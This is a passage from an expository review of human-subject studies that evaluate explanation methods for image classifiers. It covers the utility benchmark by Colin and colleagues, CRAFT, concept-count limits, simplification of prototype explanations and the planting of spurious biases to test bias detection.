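During a test, the current session's five training images stay at the top of the screen, in an area that Colin and colleagues call the reservoir, so participants have less to remember. Memory was a problem for some of Hase and Bansal's participants because they could not look back at their 16 examples while making predictions. Even with the reservoir, participants still have to remember anything they learned from earlier sessions.

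It also lets participants find the training image that most resembles the test image and copy the model's answer, without forming any rule. However, people in the baseline condition can do this too, so this shortcut should raise scores both with and without explanations.

The reservoir also allows a simple check on attention. In each test, the researchers add a catch trial, an image identical to one of that session's training images. The correct answer is still on the screen or a short scroll away, so anyone who gets it wrong is probably not paying attention. Colin and colleagues excluded participants who failed any of the three catch trials. Someone who clicked at random would still pass all three one time in eight, which is one reason to include the practice session and the quiz as well.

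About 30 people per condition remained after screening, or roughly 720 across the 24 groups in the three scenarios, so screening removed more than a third of the recruits. The scores therefore apply to people who read instructions carefully and can use a heatmap, and a less attentive user might gain less from the same explanation. Participants were assigned to conditions after the practice session and the quiz, so exclusions at those stages can't favour one condition. Exclusions based on catch trials could introduce such a bias if one kind of map bored or confused people more than another, causing more of its weaker participants to fail.

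### Why the test images have no explanations

An explanation can reveal the model's answer. Doshi-Velez and Kim originally proposed giving people an input with its explanation and asking them to predict the output. Hase and Bansal point out that many methods make this trivial. LIME, for example, displays the model's predicted probability along with the important features, so a participant can simply read off the answer. Hase and Bansal name three earlier studies that used the same items for explaining and testing.

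Leakage can be less obvious with images. If researchers showed CRAFT's example crops for the predicted class next to a test image, crops of wolves would reveal that the model had answered "wolf".

Leakage does not always produce high scores. One of the three studies on Hase and Bansal's list, by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, used a model that answers questions about pictures. According to the review of earlier studies in *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), visual attributions did not help people predict the model's behavior. People may not notice a clue or know how to read it. But when scores rise in a study that shows explanations during the test, the researcher can't easily tell whether participants learned how the model works or how to decode its explanations.

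Colin and colleagues avoid the problem by showing maps only with the training images, where participants can already see the model's answers. A participant who does well on the test must have learned something from the training examples that applies to other images. This design suits explanations meant to teach people how a model behaves, but it is less suitable for a tool that always shows a map beside each decision, because the test does not measure how well people use a map while they are looking at it.

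### Keeping prior knowledge out of the score

Most people can tell a husky from a wolf, so they could predict many of a model's answers just by naming the true class. When such knowledge could help, Colin and colleagues, like Hase and Bansal, choose images so that the model is right on half of them. A participant who always names the true class then scores 50 per cent, the same as someone guessing between two classes. The split can't be exact in a test of seven images.

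The balance also helps in the husky scenario. The classifier relies on the background, so it tends to misclassify animals in an unexpected setting, such as a husky in the snow. For these images, participants who think the model recognises the animal will make different predictions from those who think it recognises the snow.

Even when a model is right on exactly half the images, participants may score well by always predicting its most common answer. If a model answers "wolf" for 9 out of 12 images and is right on 6, a participant who always predicts "wolf" will score 75 per cent. Hase and Bansal prevented this in their forward tests by using equal numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, which also made each answer equally common. They told participants about this balance and used a screening test to check that participants understood it.

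Balancing also makes the classifier look far worse than it is, because participants see it fail on half of the images and learn little about how often it fails in ordinary use. The test measures whether people can predict the model's answers on a deliberately difficult selection of images. A developer who wants to know how well people anticipate the model in ordinary use would need a more typical selection.

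Laypeople know little about the leaves, so the true class can't help them much, though it might if the researchers displayed it. Hase and Bansal showed the true label with each training example. Colin and colleagues leave true labels out of all three scenarios, and Fel argues in his thesis that they serve no purpose in such a study and can bias participants. Someone who sees the true label next to the model's answer may start learning to identify the leaves instead of learning the model's rule.

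Labels may be worth showing in the fox scenario, where the aim is to understand failures. A developer investigating a failure normally knows that the model was wrong. Without labels, a participant who can't tell a kit fox from a red fox can't know whether the model's answer is a mistake. Leaving out the labels keeps the three scenarios comparable but makes the fox scenario less like the work it is meant to imitate.

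### Different people in each condition

In Hase and Bansal's forward test, each participant studied 16 examples without explanations, then predicted the model's answers to 16 or 32 new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the answers to the same new cases again. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations, since nothing else in the material had changed.

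Fel objects that the order was always the same. By the second round, participants had looked at the examples again and had already thought about each question once. Either could raise their scores even if the explanations were useless. Fatigue could lower their scores and hide a real benefit.

Colin and colleagues avoid both by using different people in each condition. Each person goes through the three sessions once, with one kind of explanation or none. This design needs more participants because one group may do better just by having more able people, whereas differences in ability largely cancel out when the same person takes a test twice. Hase and Bansal set a minimum of three complete tests for each combination of method and dataset, while Colin and colleagues had about 30 people in each group.

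Using separate groups also makes it easier to add a method later. A researcher with a new method can recruit one group, run it through the same sessions and compare it with the existing baseline. The CRAFT paper by Fel and colleagues reports the same baseline and control scores as Colin and colleagues. Such a comparison assumes that the new recruits are as skilled and attentive as the earlier ones. If they are more attentive, the new method will look better than it is, and researchers won't be able to detect the error from the score.

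### What a picture can do without information

A heatmap that contains no information about the model may still make people look longer at the image or notice a part they would otherwise have missed. A group with heatmaps could then beat the baseline for reasons unrelated to explanation. The control condition is meant to detect this, much as a placebo does in a drug trial.

Colin and colleagues use a bottom-up saliency map as the control picture. It marks the regions of an image that stand out visually. Unlike an attribution map, it is calculated from the image alone, so it would be the same for any classifier. It is a more demanding control than random blobs because participants see a plausible heatmap that often follows the contents of the photograph.

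The results, as average accuracy over the three sessions, were:

| Scenario | Baseline | Control | Control divided by baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 61.6% | 58.6% | 0.95 |
| Leaves | 75.2% | 76.7% | 1.02 |
| Foxes | 59.9% | 56.1% | 0.94 |

An uninformative heatmap did not raise accuracy much in any scenario, so the mere presence of a heatmap is unlikely to explain a large gain from a real attribution map, such as Grad-CAM's with the huskies.

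Colin and colleagues remark that a wrong explanation is worse than none. Their figures fit this claim in two scenarios but not in the leaves scenario, where the control group did slightly better than the baseline. All three differences are small for groups of this size, and they vary between sessions. In the fox scenario, the control group was 1.9 points ahead of the baseline in the first session and 10.3 points behind in the third.

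A control map that highlights conspicuous regions isn't necessarily wrong. It can mislead if the model uses the background, because it may highlight the animal instead. With a leaf, it may happen to mark an edge or a vein that the model does use. The harm a control map does probably depends on where it points, so the experiment can't establish a general rule about wrong explanations.

### Calculating the Utility score

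Colin and colleagues measure usefulness by comparing the accuracy of people trained with explanations with the accuracy of people trained without them. After *K* training images, the score is:

$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P\big(\psi_K^{\text{explained}}(x) = f(x)\big)}{P\big(\psi_K^{\text{baseline}}(x) = f(x)\big)}$$

Here *f(x)* is the model's answer to a new image *x*, and $\psi_K(x)$ is the answer predicted by a participant who has studied *K* images. The numerator is the probability that a participant trained with explanations predicts the model's answer correctly, and the denominator is the same probability for the baseline. Researchers estimate both from the share of correct predictions in the test. A score of 1 means the explanations made no difference, and a score below 1 means people did worse with them.

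For the huskies and wolves, the results with Grad-CAM were:

| | After 5 images | After 10 images | After 15 images | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline accuracy | 55.7% | 66.2% | 62.9% | 61.6% |
| Grad-CAM accuracy | 77.6% | 85.7% | 84.1% | 82.5% |
| Utility-*K* | 1.39 | 1.29 | 1.34 | |

The overall Utility score is the ratio of the two averages:

$$\text{Utility} = \frac{(77.6 + 85.7 + 84.1)/3}{(55.7 + 66.2 + 62.9)/3} = \frac{82.5}{61.6} = 1.34$$

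The average participant with Grad-CAM predicted about 17 of 21 test images correctly, compared with 13 without maps. Utility-*K* was highest after five images, even though accuracy with Grad-CAM was lowest then, because the baseline group had hardly learned anything. That group improved by about ten points in the next session from the examples alone. Maps therefore help partly by letting people learn faster at first, and the overall score does not show how the benefit changes over time.

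Colin and colleagues describe the overall score as the area under the curve of Utility-*K* plotted against *K*, but this does not quite match the published numbers. Joining the three Grad-CAM points with straight lines gives an area of 13.3 between 5 and 15 images. Dividing that by the interval's width of 10 gives 1.33, while the reported score is 1.34.

A caption in the CRAFT paper describes the ratio of averages instead. Integrated Gradients scored 67.4, 72.8 and 73.2 per cent in the same scenario. With these scores, the ratio of averages is 1.15, as reported, whereas the average of the three Utility-*K* values would be 1.16 and the area divided by its width would be 1.14. Differences this small don't affect any conclusion about usefulness, but anyone adding a new method to the table should use the same formula as the existing entries.

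The wording on the study's software page can also cause confusion, because Colin and colleagues say there that they compute the score from the "relative improvement" in accuracy. Grad-CAM's relative improvement in the usual sense would be 34 per cent, or 0.34, but its Utility score is 1.34.

Dividing by the baseline adjusts for some models being easier to predict than others. Without maps, people already predicted 75 per cent of the answers about leaves, so 80 per cent with maps would be a modest gain, whereas it would be a large gain in the husky scenario. But the ratio doesn't account for random guessing, which is right half the time when there are two classes. The baseline group scored 11.6 points above that level and the Grad-CAM group 32.5, almost three times as many. A Utility of 1.34 can therefore understate how much more people learned with the maps.

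Speed is another possible measure of learning, besides accuracy. Colin and colleagues checked whether people worked faster with more useful explanations and found no such trend. The average total time per group ranged from about two and a half minutes for Grad-CAM on the leaves to just over four and a half minutes for occlusion on the foxes. The group with the highest Utility was also the fastest in the husky scenario, but not for the leaves.

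### What a study costs and leaves out

Colin and colleagues estimate that testing one method in one scenario costs $50. Thirty payments of $1.40 use $42 of that, leaving only $8 for participants who fail the screening. At $50 each, all 24 groups would cost $1,200, and testing a new method in the three scenarios would cost $150 as long as the existing baseline still applies. These figures exclude the researcher's time for choosing images, preparing explanations and building the interface.

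A prediction study is cheap for an experiment with people, but it is slower and more expensive than computing a score. Fel and colleagues list the lack of a mathematical measure of how well people understand concepts as a limitation of CRAFT, and say that developing one should be a priority for the field. Until there is one, a developer with ten versions of a method can compute a faithfulness score for all of them in an afternoon but will probably test only one or two with people.

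Colin and colleagues also limited their experiments to attribution methods, although the procedure works with any explanation that people can study during training. Their participants were online workers who spent a few minutes with each model and saw at most 15 explained images. A botanist who worked with the leaf classifier for months could learn things from the same maps that no layperson would notice in a few minutes. She might also learn so much from the model's answers alone that the maps would add little.

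## Presenting different kinds of explanation fairly

Fel and colleagues tested CRAFT on the benchmark by Colin and colleagues, but the Grad-CAM and CRAFT groups studied very different material. Both groups saw the model's answer with each training image. The Grad-CAM group also saw one heatmap, while the CRAFT group saw heatmaps for separate concepts and groups of crops from other images in the class.

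These crops could help people for reasons unrelated to concepts. CRAFT takes them from images that the model has assigned to the class, so each crop is another example of the model's behaviour. If the display for "wolf" held 30 crops, a participant would see parts of up to 30 "wolf" images in addition to the training images. The participant might notice the snow in that many pictures even if no algorithm had sorted them.

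Some concept displays contain far more than a single heatmap. *LLEXICORP* (2025) describes a questionnaire about the five most relevant concepts for one prediction. For each concept, participants see a heatmap on the original image, a collection of typical images with a heatmap on each, and a written description. They then see a summary of all five. If people understood a model better after seeing all this than after seeing one Grad-CAM map, the cause could be the concepts, the extra images, the text or the extra time spent looking.

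A reasonable rule is to keep anything a researcher could just as easily have given either group the same for both, and to leave each method's own output unchanged.

### Images, formats and names

The number of images is the easiest thing to equalise. *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) compared three displays: concepts, altered images that change the model's answer, and a plain grid of images sorted by the model's output. Each display contained 50 images, which for the concepts meant five concepts with two rows of five images each. The other two displays had columns running from one class to the other. The concepts tracked the model's answer too loosely for this layout, so a column for one class would have included members of the other. Sixt and colleagues therefore gave the concepts a different layout and kept only the number of images the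 same.

When a study compares concept-based explanations with attribution maps, the attribution group should get as many extra images as the concept group, each with its map. The concept method should still choose and group its own images, because finding informative examples is part of its purpose. Even with equal numbers of images, the two groups may not get equal information, since a crop shows less of a scene than a whole photograph.

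To compare several concept methods, Elisha and colleagues kept each method's ten most influential concepts per class, with ten typical images for each concept. A shared maximum would be fairer than a fixed number. It would let a method that can explain a class with three concepts benefit from its brevity, while still limiting a method that needs forty.

Attribution maps also need a common format. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) describes a study of four methods that presented each map as a heatmap beside a masked copy of the image. Every participant saw five maps from each method in random order. Using the same colours, size and transparency for all maps removes differences unrelated to the methods.

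Drawing boxes around the important regions goes further and makes attribution maps and concept regions look alike. But the researcher has to choose the threshold for drawing a box, and boxes hide the specks in a gradient map and the blur in a Grad-CAM map. Real users would have to cope with the specks and blur, so these should normally stay visible. Boxes make sense if the only question is which region a method selects.

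A heatmap on the example images can change what people take a concept to be. The instructions in *FaCT* (2025) give the example of images that all seem to show the colour black. The heatmap marks only part of the black area, so black can't be the concept. If a method produces such maps, participants should see them, and preferably a second group should see the same images without them.

Names likewise belong in the display for ConEx, which produces them. If a researcher wrote names under CRAFT's crops, the study would also test the researcher's interpretation.

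In *Interactivity x Explainability*, Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025) compared different presentations of the same type of explanation. Their 24 participants saw mock-ups of heatmaps, concepts and prototypes (typical image regions from the training data) for a bird classifier, each in four formats. One format was static, one had a slider that hid or revealed parts of the explanation, one showed a bird part's name or location when the user pointed at it, and one let users edit the bird and see how the explanation changed. To make the static versions more alike, Panigrahi and colleagues drew concept scores as bars and crossed out concepts missing from the image, so that the explanation applied only to that image.

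Participants preferred the pointing version to the static one and found it easier to connect image regions with names. Their ratings of how well they understood the model did not differ significantly between formats. The static concept explanations confused sixteen people, six of whom reached a more accurate interpretation by editing the bird. Format therefore affects whether people like an explanation and how easily they can navigate it. However, the study did not measure how well participants could predict the classifier's answers, and the formats differed in more than interactivity. For example, the heatmap with a slider no longer had a colour gradient.

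### How many concepts people can use

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, studied explanations that add up the weights of named concepts. The score for a class is

$$s = b + \sum_i w_i z_i$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if concept *i* is in the image and 0 if it isn't, $w_i$ is the concept's weight, and *b* is a constant. In their example for "golf course", grass has a weight of 2.61, sky 1.85, person 1.03, road −0.87, wall −1.75 and building −1.94, and the constant is 3.71. A photograph with only grass and sky scores 2.61 + 1.85 + 3.71 = 8.17. One with a building, sky, a person and a road scores 3.78 for "golf course" but 5.83 for "street", so the explanation predicts "street".

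The study had 125 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, who each saw one type of explanation. Three groups got explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts. They ticked the concepts they could see in a photograph while the scores of four unnamed scene types updated on the screen, then chose the scene they thought the model had predicted. A fourth group saw no concepts, only ten example photographs that the model had assigned to each scene type.

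| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 25 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| Share of the concepts present that people ticked | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | |
| Median time per image | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s | 11.6 s |
| Accuracy at predicting the model | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |

People missed more concepts and took longer as the list grew. Their prediction accuracy barely changed, and concepts offered little or no advantage over example photographs. With 25 people in most groups and standard deviations between 22 and 30 points, even the largest gap in accuracy, 4.8 points, could easily be due to chance.

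The test conditions favoured the concept-based explanations. Ramaswamy and colleagues used only photographs for which ticking the correct concepts would give the model's answer. They also took each participant's prediction to be the scene that scored highest given the concepts the participant had ticked, so misreading the scores could not lower the result. Participants could see the explanations during the test, unlike in the study by Colin and colleagues. The results therefore show how well people can apply an explanation in front of them, but are little evidence of what they would remember.

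In the second part, participants saw how often explanations of different lengths matched the model's answers and chose the length they preferred. Longer explanations matched more often, but only 6 per cent of participants chose the longest, with 64 concepts. Another 21 per cent chose 32 concepts, 33 per cent chose 16, 28 per cent chose 8 and the remaining 12 per cent chose 4. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore recommend using at most 32 concepts, whereas some existing methods use as many as 1,197.

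There is a good case for limiting the number of concepts, but a weak one for setting the limit at 32. Nobody did the prediction task with more than 32 concepts, so the study can't show that performance collapses beyond that number. As the number of concepts increased up to 32, accuracy stayed level, but participants took longer and missed more concepts. Since 73 per cent of participants preferred 16 concepts or fewer, 16 would be just as defensible a limit.

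### Where named concepts come from

Methods that use named concepts usually need a probe dataset, a collection of images in which people have labelled the concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same scene classifier with two such datasets, ADE20k and Pascal. The main concepts for a hockey arena were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal.

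Other methods had the same problem. A method that labels individual units of the network gave the same unit the label "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. According to the appendix, 69 of 123 units received radically different labels, though the main text gives 60. Ramaswamy and colleagues also computed TCAV's concept vectors with both datasets and compared their directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The average similarity over 32 concepts was below 0.1, even though the vectors detected their concepts well.

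Some of this comes from the pictures. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room. If participants did badly with the Pascal explanation, the cause might be the choice of images rather than the method. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset that resembles the model's training data. A benchmark should also use the same probe dataset for every method that needs one. CRAFT doesn't need labelled concepts, but it too can only find patterns that occur in the images it receives.

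A concept can also be harder to learn than the class it is supposed to explain. Explaining "bedroom" by "bed" assumes that the network detects the bed first, so beds ought to be easier to learn than bedrooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained simple classifiers for the concepts and scored them by normalised average precision. This measures how reliably a classifier ranks images with the concept above those without it, adjusted for how common the concept is. The median score was 7.6 per cent for concepts from a widely used probe collection and 37.5 per cent for the scene classes. Bathrooms scored 43.3 per cent, while toilets scored 39.9, showers 18.8 and screen doors 9.6.

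These results cast doubt on the explanations but don't prove them wrong. Some concepts had little more than ten labelled images, so a low score may partly reflect too few examples. The recommendation to use only concepts that are easier to learn than the class still makes sense for a study with people, because they may also struggle to spot some concepts, such as a screen door, in a photograph.

### Time and instruction

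People given the same number of images may spend very different amounts of time on them. In the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, people with 32 concepts spent four times as long on each image as people with example photographs, who could therefore have worked through four times as many images in the same time. A sensible compromise is to set the same generous time limit for everyone, let people finish early, and report how long they took, so that slow reading counts against a method. The limit should be generous because a tight one can hide what a method could achieve. Some participants in the study by Panigrahi and colleagues wanted more than the roughly two minutes they had for each explanation.

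A heatmap takes a few sentences to introduce, while sets of image crops with importance scores take longer, so tutorials of equal length would leave one group of participants less prepared. Researchers should instead require all participants to reach the same level of skill before the experiment starts. They should also report how many people failed to reach it with each method, since excluding more people from one group than another can bias the comparison.

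Even a careful tutorial may not teach people to read concept images correctly. Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, showed 59 people photographs of trespassers near railway tracks. A simulated AI judged each situation "dangerous" or "not dangerous", and five more images showed what it supposedly treated as similar. If all five shared the photograph's background, this suggested that the AI was relying on the background, which was irrelevant to the danger. A five-and-a-half-minute video had explained how such images work and warned that too much similarity might mean the AI would fail on other images.

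Participants rated the AI's performance from 0 to 100. They gave it 60.1 when the person was as far from the tracks in all five images as in the photograph, and 48.5 when the distance varied. The ratings were 55.0 when the background stayed the same and 53.6 when it varied, but this difference was not significant. Five people clearly preferred varied backgrounds, while 14 preferred identical ones. Müller and Klausing suggest that people may not recognise when an AI relies on irrelevant features. It is unclear from the ratings whether participants overlooked the repeated background or noticed it and didn't mind.

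Captions are also a form of instruction. In an earlier railway study, *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (2025), participants saw a photograph with highlighted areas, captioned as what the AI had attended to, next to a concept image, captioned as what the AI had seen. Müller and Klausing report that participants rated the AI as poorly when the concept image generalised over a person's action as when it showed the wrong action. The wording may have contributed to this result, because someone who took the captions literally would expect the two pictures to match. When the wording differs between methods, researchers should test it in a pilot study.

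### The dispute over simplification

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) faced a harder problem in *HIVE*, which compares heatmaps with explanations based on prototypes. One of the models they tested, ProtoPNet, classifies birds by comparing regions of a photograph with ten prototypes for each of 200 species. A full explanation of one prediction contains ten prototypes, their source images, heatmaps, similarity scores and weights. After pilot studies, Kim and colleagues removed most of this and showed mainly which image region matched which prototype.

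They simplified ProtoTree even more. This model classifies an image by making up to ten decisions in a tree of 511 decision nodes. Pilot participants found this overwhelming, so in the main study the model made all but the last two decisions. Participants made those two by judging whether each node's prototype appeared in the photograph, which led them to one of four species. Before this task, participants worked through an introduction to decision trees and two warm-up exercises.

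Kim and colleagues say they made these changes so that people with little knowledge of machine learning could do the task. If nobody can follow an explanation, everyone performs at about chance and the results give no information about its content. A designer preparing ProtoTree for users would probably cut it down too. The researchers tried to present each method as favourably as possible, which also makes poor results more convincing.

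Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation's digestibility is "an inherent part of what we are trying to evaluate". Simplifying explanations for a study mostly helps complicated methods, since Grad-CAM produces one heatmap and has little to remove. The resulting score applies to the shortened explanation, although the claim to faithfulness is usually about the full one. Ramaswamy and colleagues made a similar adjustment when they gave the group with 32 concepts five photographs each instead of ten, because the full set had made the study "too long and overwhelming". The need for this cut is a finding about 32-concept explanations, but their accuracy figures don't show it.

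The objection is strong enough that researchers should not present results for a simplified version as results for the full method. They can test the full and shortened versions with separate groups. If people in the pilot study cannot use the full version, researchers should report that with the main results. An explanation that is easy to understand is of little use if it no longer describes the model, so it would also help to report how often the shortened version still leads to the model's answer, as Ramaswamy and colleagues did for explanations with different numbers of concepts.

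### Separating the parts of CRAFT

Fel and colleagues took a first step towards separating the parts of their own display. They included a condition, CRAFTCO, in which participants saw the groups of crops but no heatmaps showing where each concept was. The aim was a fair comparison with ACE, whose participants also saw only global concepts. The Utility scores were:

| | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
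|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Full CRAFT | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

The difference between the last two rows estimates what the heatmaps add once people have the concepts. For the huskies and wolves, average accuracy rose from 84.8 to 94.5 per cent, a large gain, although the groups had only 22 and 32 people. (The group sizes for this scenario add up to 76, while the paper gives a total of 84.) For the leaves, full CRAFT was 7.4 points ahead in the first session and 3.9 points behind in the third, so the heatmaps may have helped people learn sooner without making them more accurate by the third session. In the fox scenario, people did worse with either version than with no explanation.

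With the huskies and wolves, concepts alone scored 1.38, about the same as Grad-CAM's 1.34, so CRAFT's advantage over Grad-CAM appears only when people get concepts and locations together. But the concepts-only group also saw more pictures than the baseline group, so its score doesn't show whether the concepts or the extra pictures helped.

To find out, researchers would need a group that sees example images without concepts. This group would see as many crops as the concepts-only group, taken at random from images in the same classes and shown in one unsorted block. If they also scored about 1.38, the concepts would have added nothing beyond extra examples. If they scored close to 1, the benefit would have come from how CRAFT selects and groups the crops. Another group could see CRAFT's crops in shuffled order, which would separate the effect of grouping from that of selection. In the study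 by Ramaswamy and colleagues, the participants with example photographs served a similar purpose, but the CRAFT experiment had no such group.

A fair test of full CRAFT against attribution also needs a group that sees the random crops with ordinary Grad-CAM maps on the training images. CRAFT's concept heatmaps come from Grad-CAM, so both groups would see the same number of pictures and the same kind of map, but only the CRAFT group would see concepts. Colin and colleagues estimate $50 for one method in one scenario, so adding this group and the one with random crops alone to all three scenarios would cost about $300.

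## Testing for bias detection

The husky classifier is useful for comparing explanation methods because researchers know its bias. With an ordinary classifier, they can't be sure whether a bias that a participant reports is real. To test bias detection, researchers therefore plant a spurious correlation in the training data, confirm that the trained model relies on it, and test whether explanations help people find it.

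### Snow behind the wolves

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately built a bad classifier. They picked 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, then trained a simple linear classifier on activations from an early layer of Google's Inception network. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

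The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions but no explanations. The classifier was right about eight photographs and wrong about two, a wolf without snow and a husky in the snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw LIME's explanations for the same photographs and answered the same questions. Three evaluators read the students' answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

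| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The gain is large, but no group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so part of it may come from the second look or from the hint in being asked again. Nearly half the students had already mentioned snow after seeing only the photographs and answers, so for them LIME confirmed one of several suspicions.

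Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether people could correct the biases they found. A text classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism scored 94.0 per cent on ordinary test data but only 57.3 per cent on websites about the same subjects, because it relied on details such as message headers and authors' names. Online workers with no training in machine learning looked at LIME's explanations and marked words for the researchers to remove before retraining. After three rounds, the classifiers did much better on the websites. People can only find a bias that appears in the examples they see, and the improvement was greater when an algorithm chose texts that covered many important words than when the texts were random.

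### Predicting the biased classifier

Colin and colleagues used the same type of network and similar photographs, but asked participants to predict the classifier's answers rather than say whether they trusted it. In the husky scenario, 242 people passed the screening. Fel and colleagues later added ACE and CRAFT. The table gives each group's average accuracy, its Utility score (accuracy relative to the group without explanations), and, where available, the p-value for the comparison with that group.

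| Explanation | Average accuracy | Utility | Compared with no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 1.34 | p < 0.001 |
| Occlusion | 74.9% | 1.22 | p = 0.01 |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 1.20 | p = 0.034 |
| Integrated Gradients | 71.1% | 1.15 | not significant |
| Gradient × Input | 65.7% | 1.06 | not significant |
| Plain gradient | 65.6% | 1.06 | not significant |
| ACE | 71.0% | 1.15 | |
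| CRAFT | 94.5% | 1.53 | |

These scores are good evidence that some heatmaps help people find a background bias. The classifier was wrong on half of the images, so the participants with Grad-CAM could not have scored so well just by recognising the animals.

Colin and colleagues suggest that the best maps did well here because they are coarse. Snow fills a large part of a photograph. A plain gradient map breaks such an area into scattered specks, so a viewer can't easily tell whether the network uses the whole background or many small details. SmoothGrad evens out the specks, while Grad-CAM and occlusion mark large patches. The researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the results, but it is plausible, and it means the ranking may not hold for a bias towards something small or thin. A benchmark for bias detection should therefore plant features of several sizes.

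Participants shown CRAFT explanations predicted nearly every answer correctly, reaching 97.3 per cent in the second session. ACE, also a concept-based method, did no better than Integrated Gradients, so concept-based methods don't all share CRAFT's advantage. The main text of the CRAFT paper gives no significance test for these scores, and when researchers later repeated the study, CRAFT scored below the baseline.

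### Planting biases in abstract animals

In the husky photographs, the snow and the animal are in different parts of the picture, so a heatmap can separate them. But many real biases involve features that affect the same pixels, such as race and gender in a photograph of a face. Sixt and colleagues wanted to test biases of this kind, with more than one per model. They avoided earlier datasets that pasted objects onto unrelated backgrounds, such as dogs onto bamboo forests, because the pictures look artificial and make people suspect the background immediately.

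Their dataset, Two4Two, contains computer-generated pictures of two abstract animals, Peeky and Stretchy. Each has four blocks for its spine and four for its legs. One pair of legs points inwards on a Peeky and outwards on a Stretchy. The program can also vary the animal's colour from red to blue, its blocks from cubes to spheres, its posture, its position and the background colour. The researchers made the two animals equally likely within a narrow range of leg positions, so that a network would learn to use other features too.

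They planted two biases, one in colour and one in block shape. Within the ambiguous range, Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue, so colour helped to tell them apart when the legs didn't. Peekies with clearly inward legs had mostly cubic blocks and Stretchies with clearly outward legs had mostly round ones, but shape was random in the ambiguous range. Shape therefore added no information beyond the legs, though a network might still learn to use it.

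Sixt and colleagues tested which attributes the trained network used by changing one attribute at a time and comparing the outputs. They recorded how often the prediction changed and how far the class score moved. They also calculated R², the share of the variation in score changes explained by a linear relationship with the attribute. A high R² means the attribute moves the score in a consistent direction.

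| Attribute | Answers that changed | Median change in score | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7% | 2.49 | 0.933 |
| Animal colour | 7.1% | 0.89 | 0.751 |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.58 | 0.307 |
| Bending | 3.6% | 0.61 | 0.000 |
| Sideways rotation | 3.5% | 0.67 | 0.001 |
| Background colour | 2.6% | 0.52 | 0.006 |

Sixt and colleagues counted legs, colour and shape as relevant, and background and posture as irrelevant. The evidence for counting shape as relevant comes almost entirely from R². Changing the animal's posture changed the network's answer nearly as often as changing the shape of its blocks did, and moved the score slightly more, but in no consistent direction. A participant who called posture relevant would have been wrong by the study's definition, though not unreasonable.

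### A grid, counterfactuals and concepts

The baseline group saw the plain grid of pictures sorted by the network's output, with columns running from "very certain Peeky" through "unsure" to "very certain Stretchy". Making such a grid requires no explanation method.

Another group saw the altered pictures, known as counterfactual images. Sixt and colleagues used an invertible network, meaning that one can run it backwards from its internal features to a picture. If *z* = φ(*x*) are the features of picture *x*, the class score is a weighted sum of them with weights *w*, plus a constant. Adding a multiple of *w* to the features and running the network backwards gives a new picture:

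$$\tilde{x} = \varphi^{-1}(z + \alpha w), \qquad \Delta s = \alpha\, w^{\mathsf{T}} w$$

The number α controls how far the score *s* moves. Each row of the display showed one animal gradually turning from a clear Peeky into a clear Stretchy, so people could see which attributes changed.

The concept group saw concepts found by a matrix factorisation like CRAFT's, but with negative entries allowed because this network's activations can be negative. The researchers extracted ten concepts and kept the five that correlated most with the class score. They showed each concept as example pictures with the corresponding region highlighted.

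Before collecting data, Sixt and colleagues registered their hypotheses, statistical tests and rules for excluding participants, so that they couldn't choose a convenient analysis afterwards. They expected counterfactuals to do better than the grid and concepts to do worse. In a preliminary study of the grid with 50 people, only 49 per cent of the 43 included in the analysis recognised that colour mattered, which left room for improvement.

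The main study had 240 participants, 80 for each display. They watched tutorial videos, had to pass comprehension tests and earned a bonus for each correct answer. They then rated five attributes as relevant or irrelevant to the system and explained each choice in writing. Two annotators read these explanations, and the researchers excluded 48 people whose answers showed copying or a serious misunderstanding. The concept group lost 21 people, the counterfactual group 18 and the grid group 9. Uneven exclusions can distort a comparison, but removing the most confused people should have raised the concept group's score.

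| Share of correct answers | Counterfactuals (62 people) | Plain grid (71) | Concepts (59) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs (relevant) | 100.0% | 85.9% | 45.8% |
| Colour (relevant) | 82.3% | 59.2% | 32.2% |
| Shape (relevant) | 90.3% | 93.0% | 32.2% |
| Background (irrelevant) | 79.0% | 95.8% | 18.6% |
| Posture (irrelevant) | 71.0% | 70.4% | 32.2% |
| All five | 84.5% | 80.8% | 32.2% |

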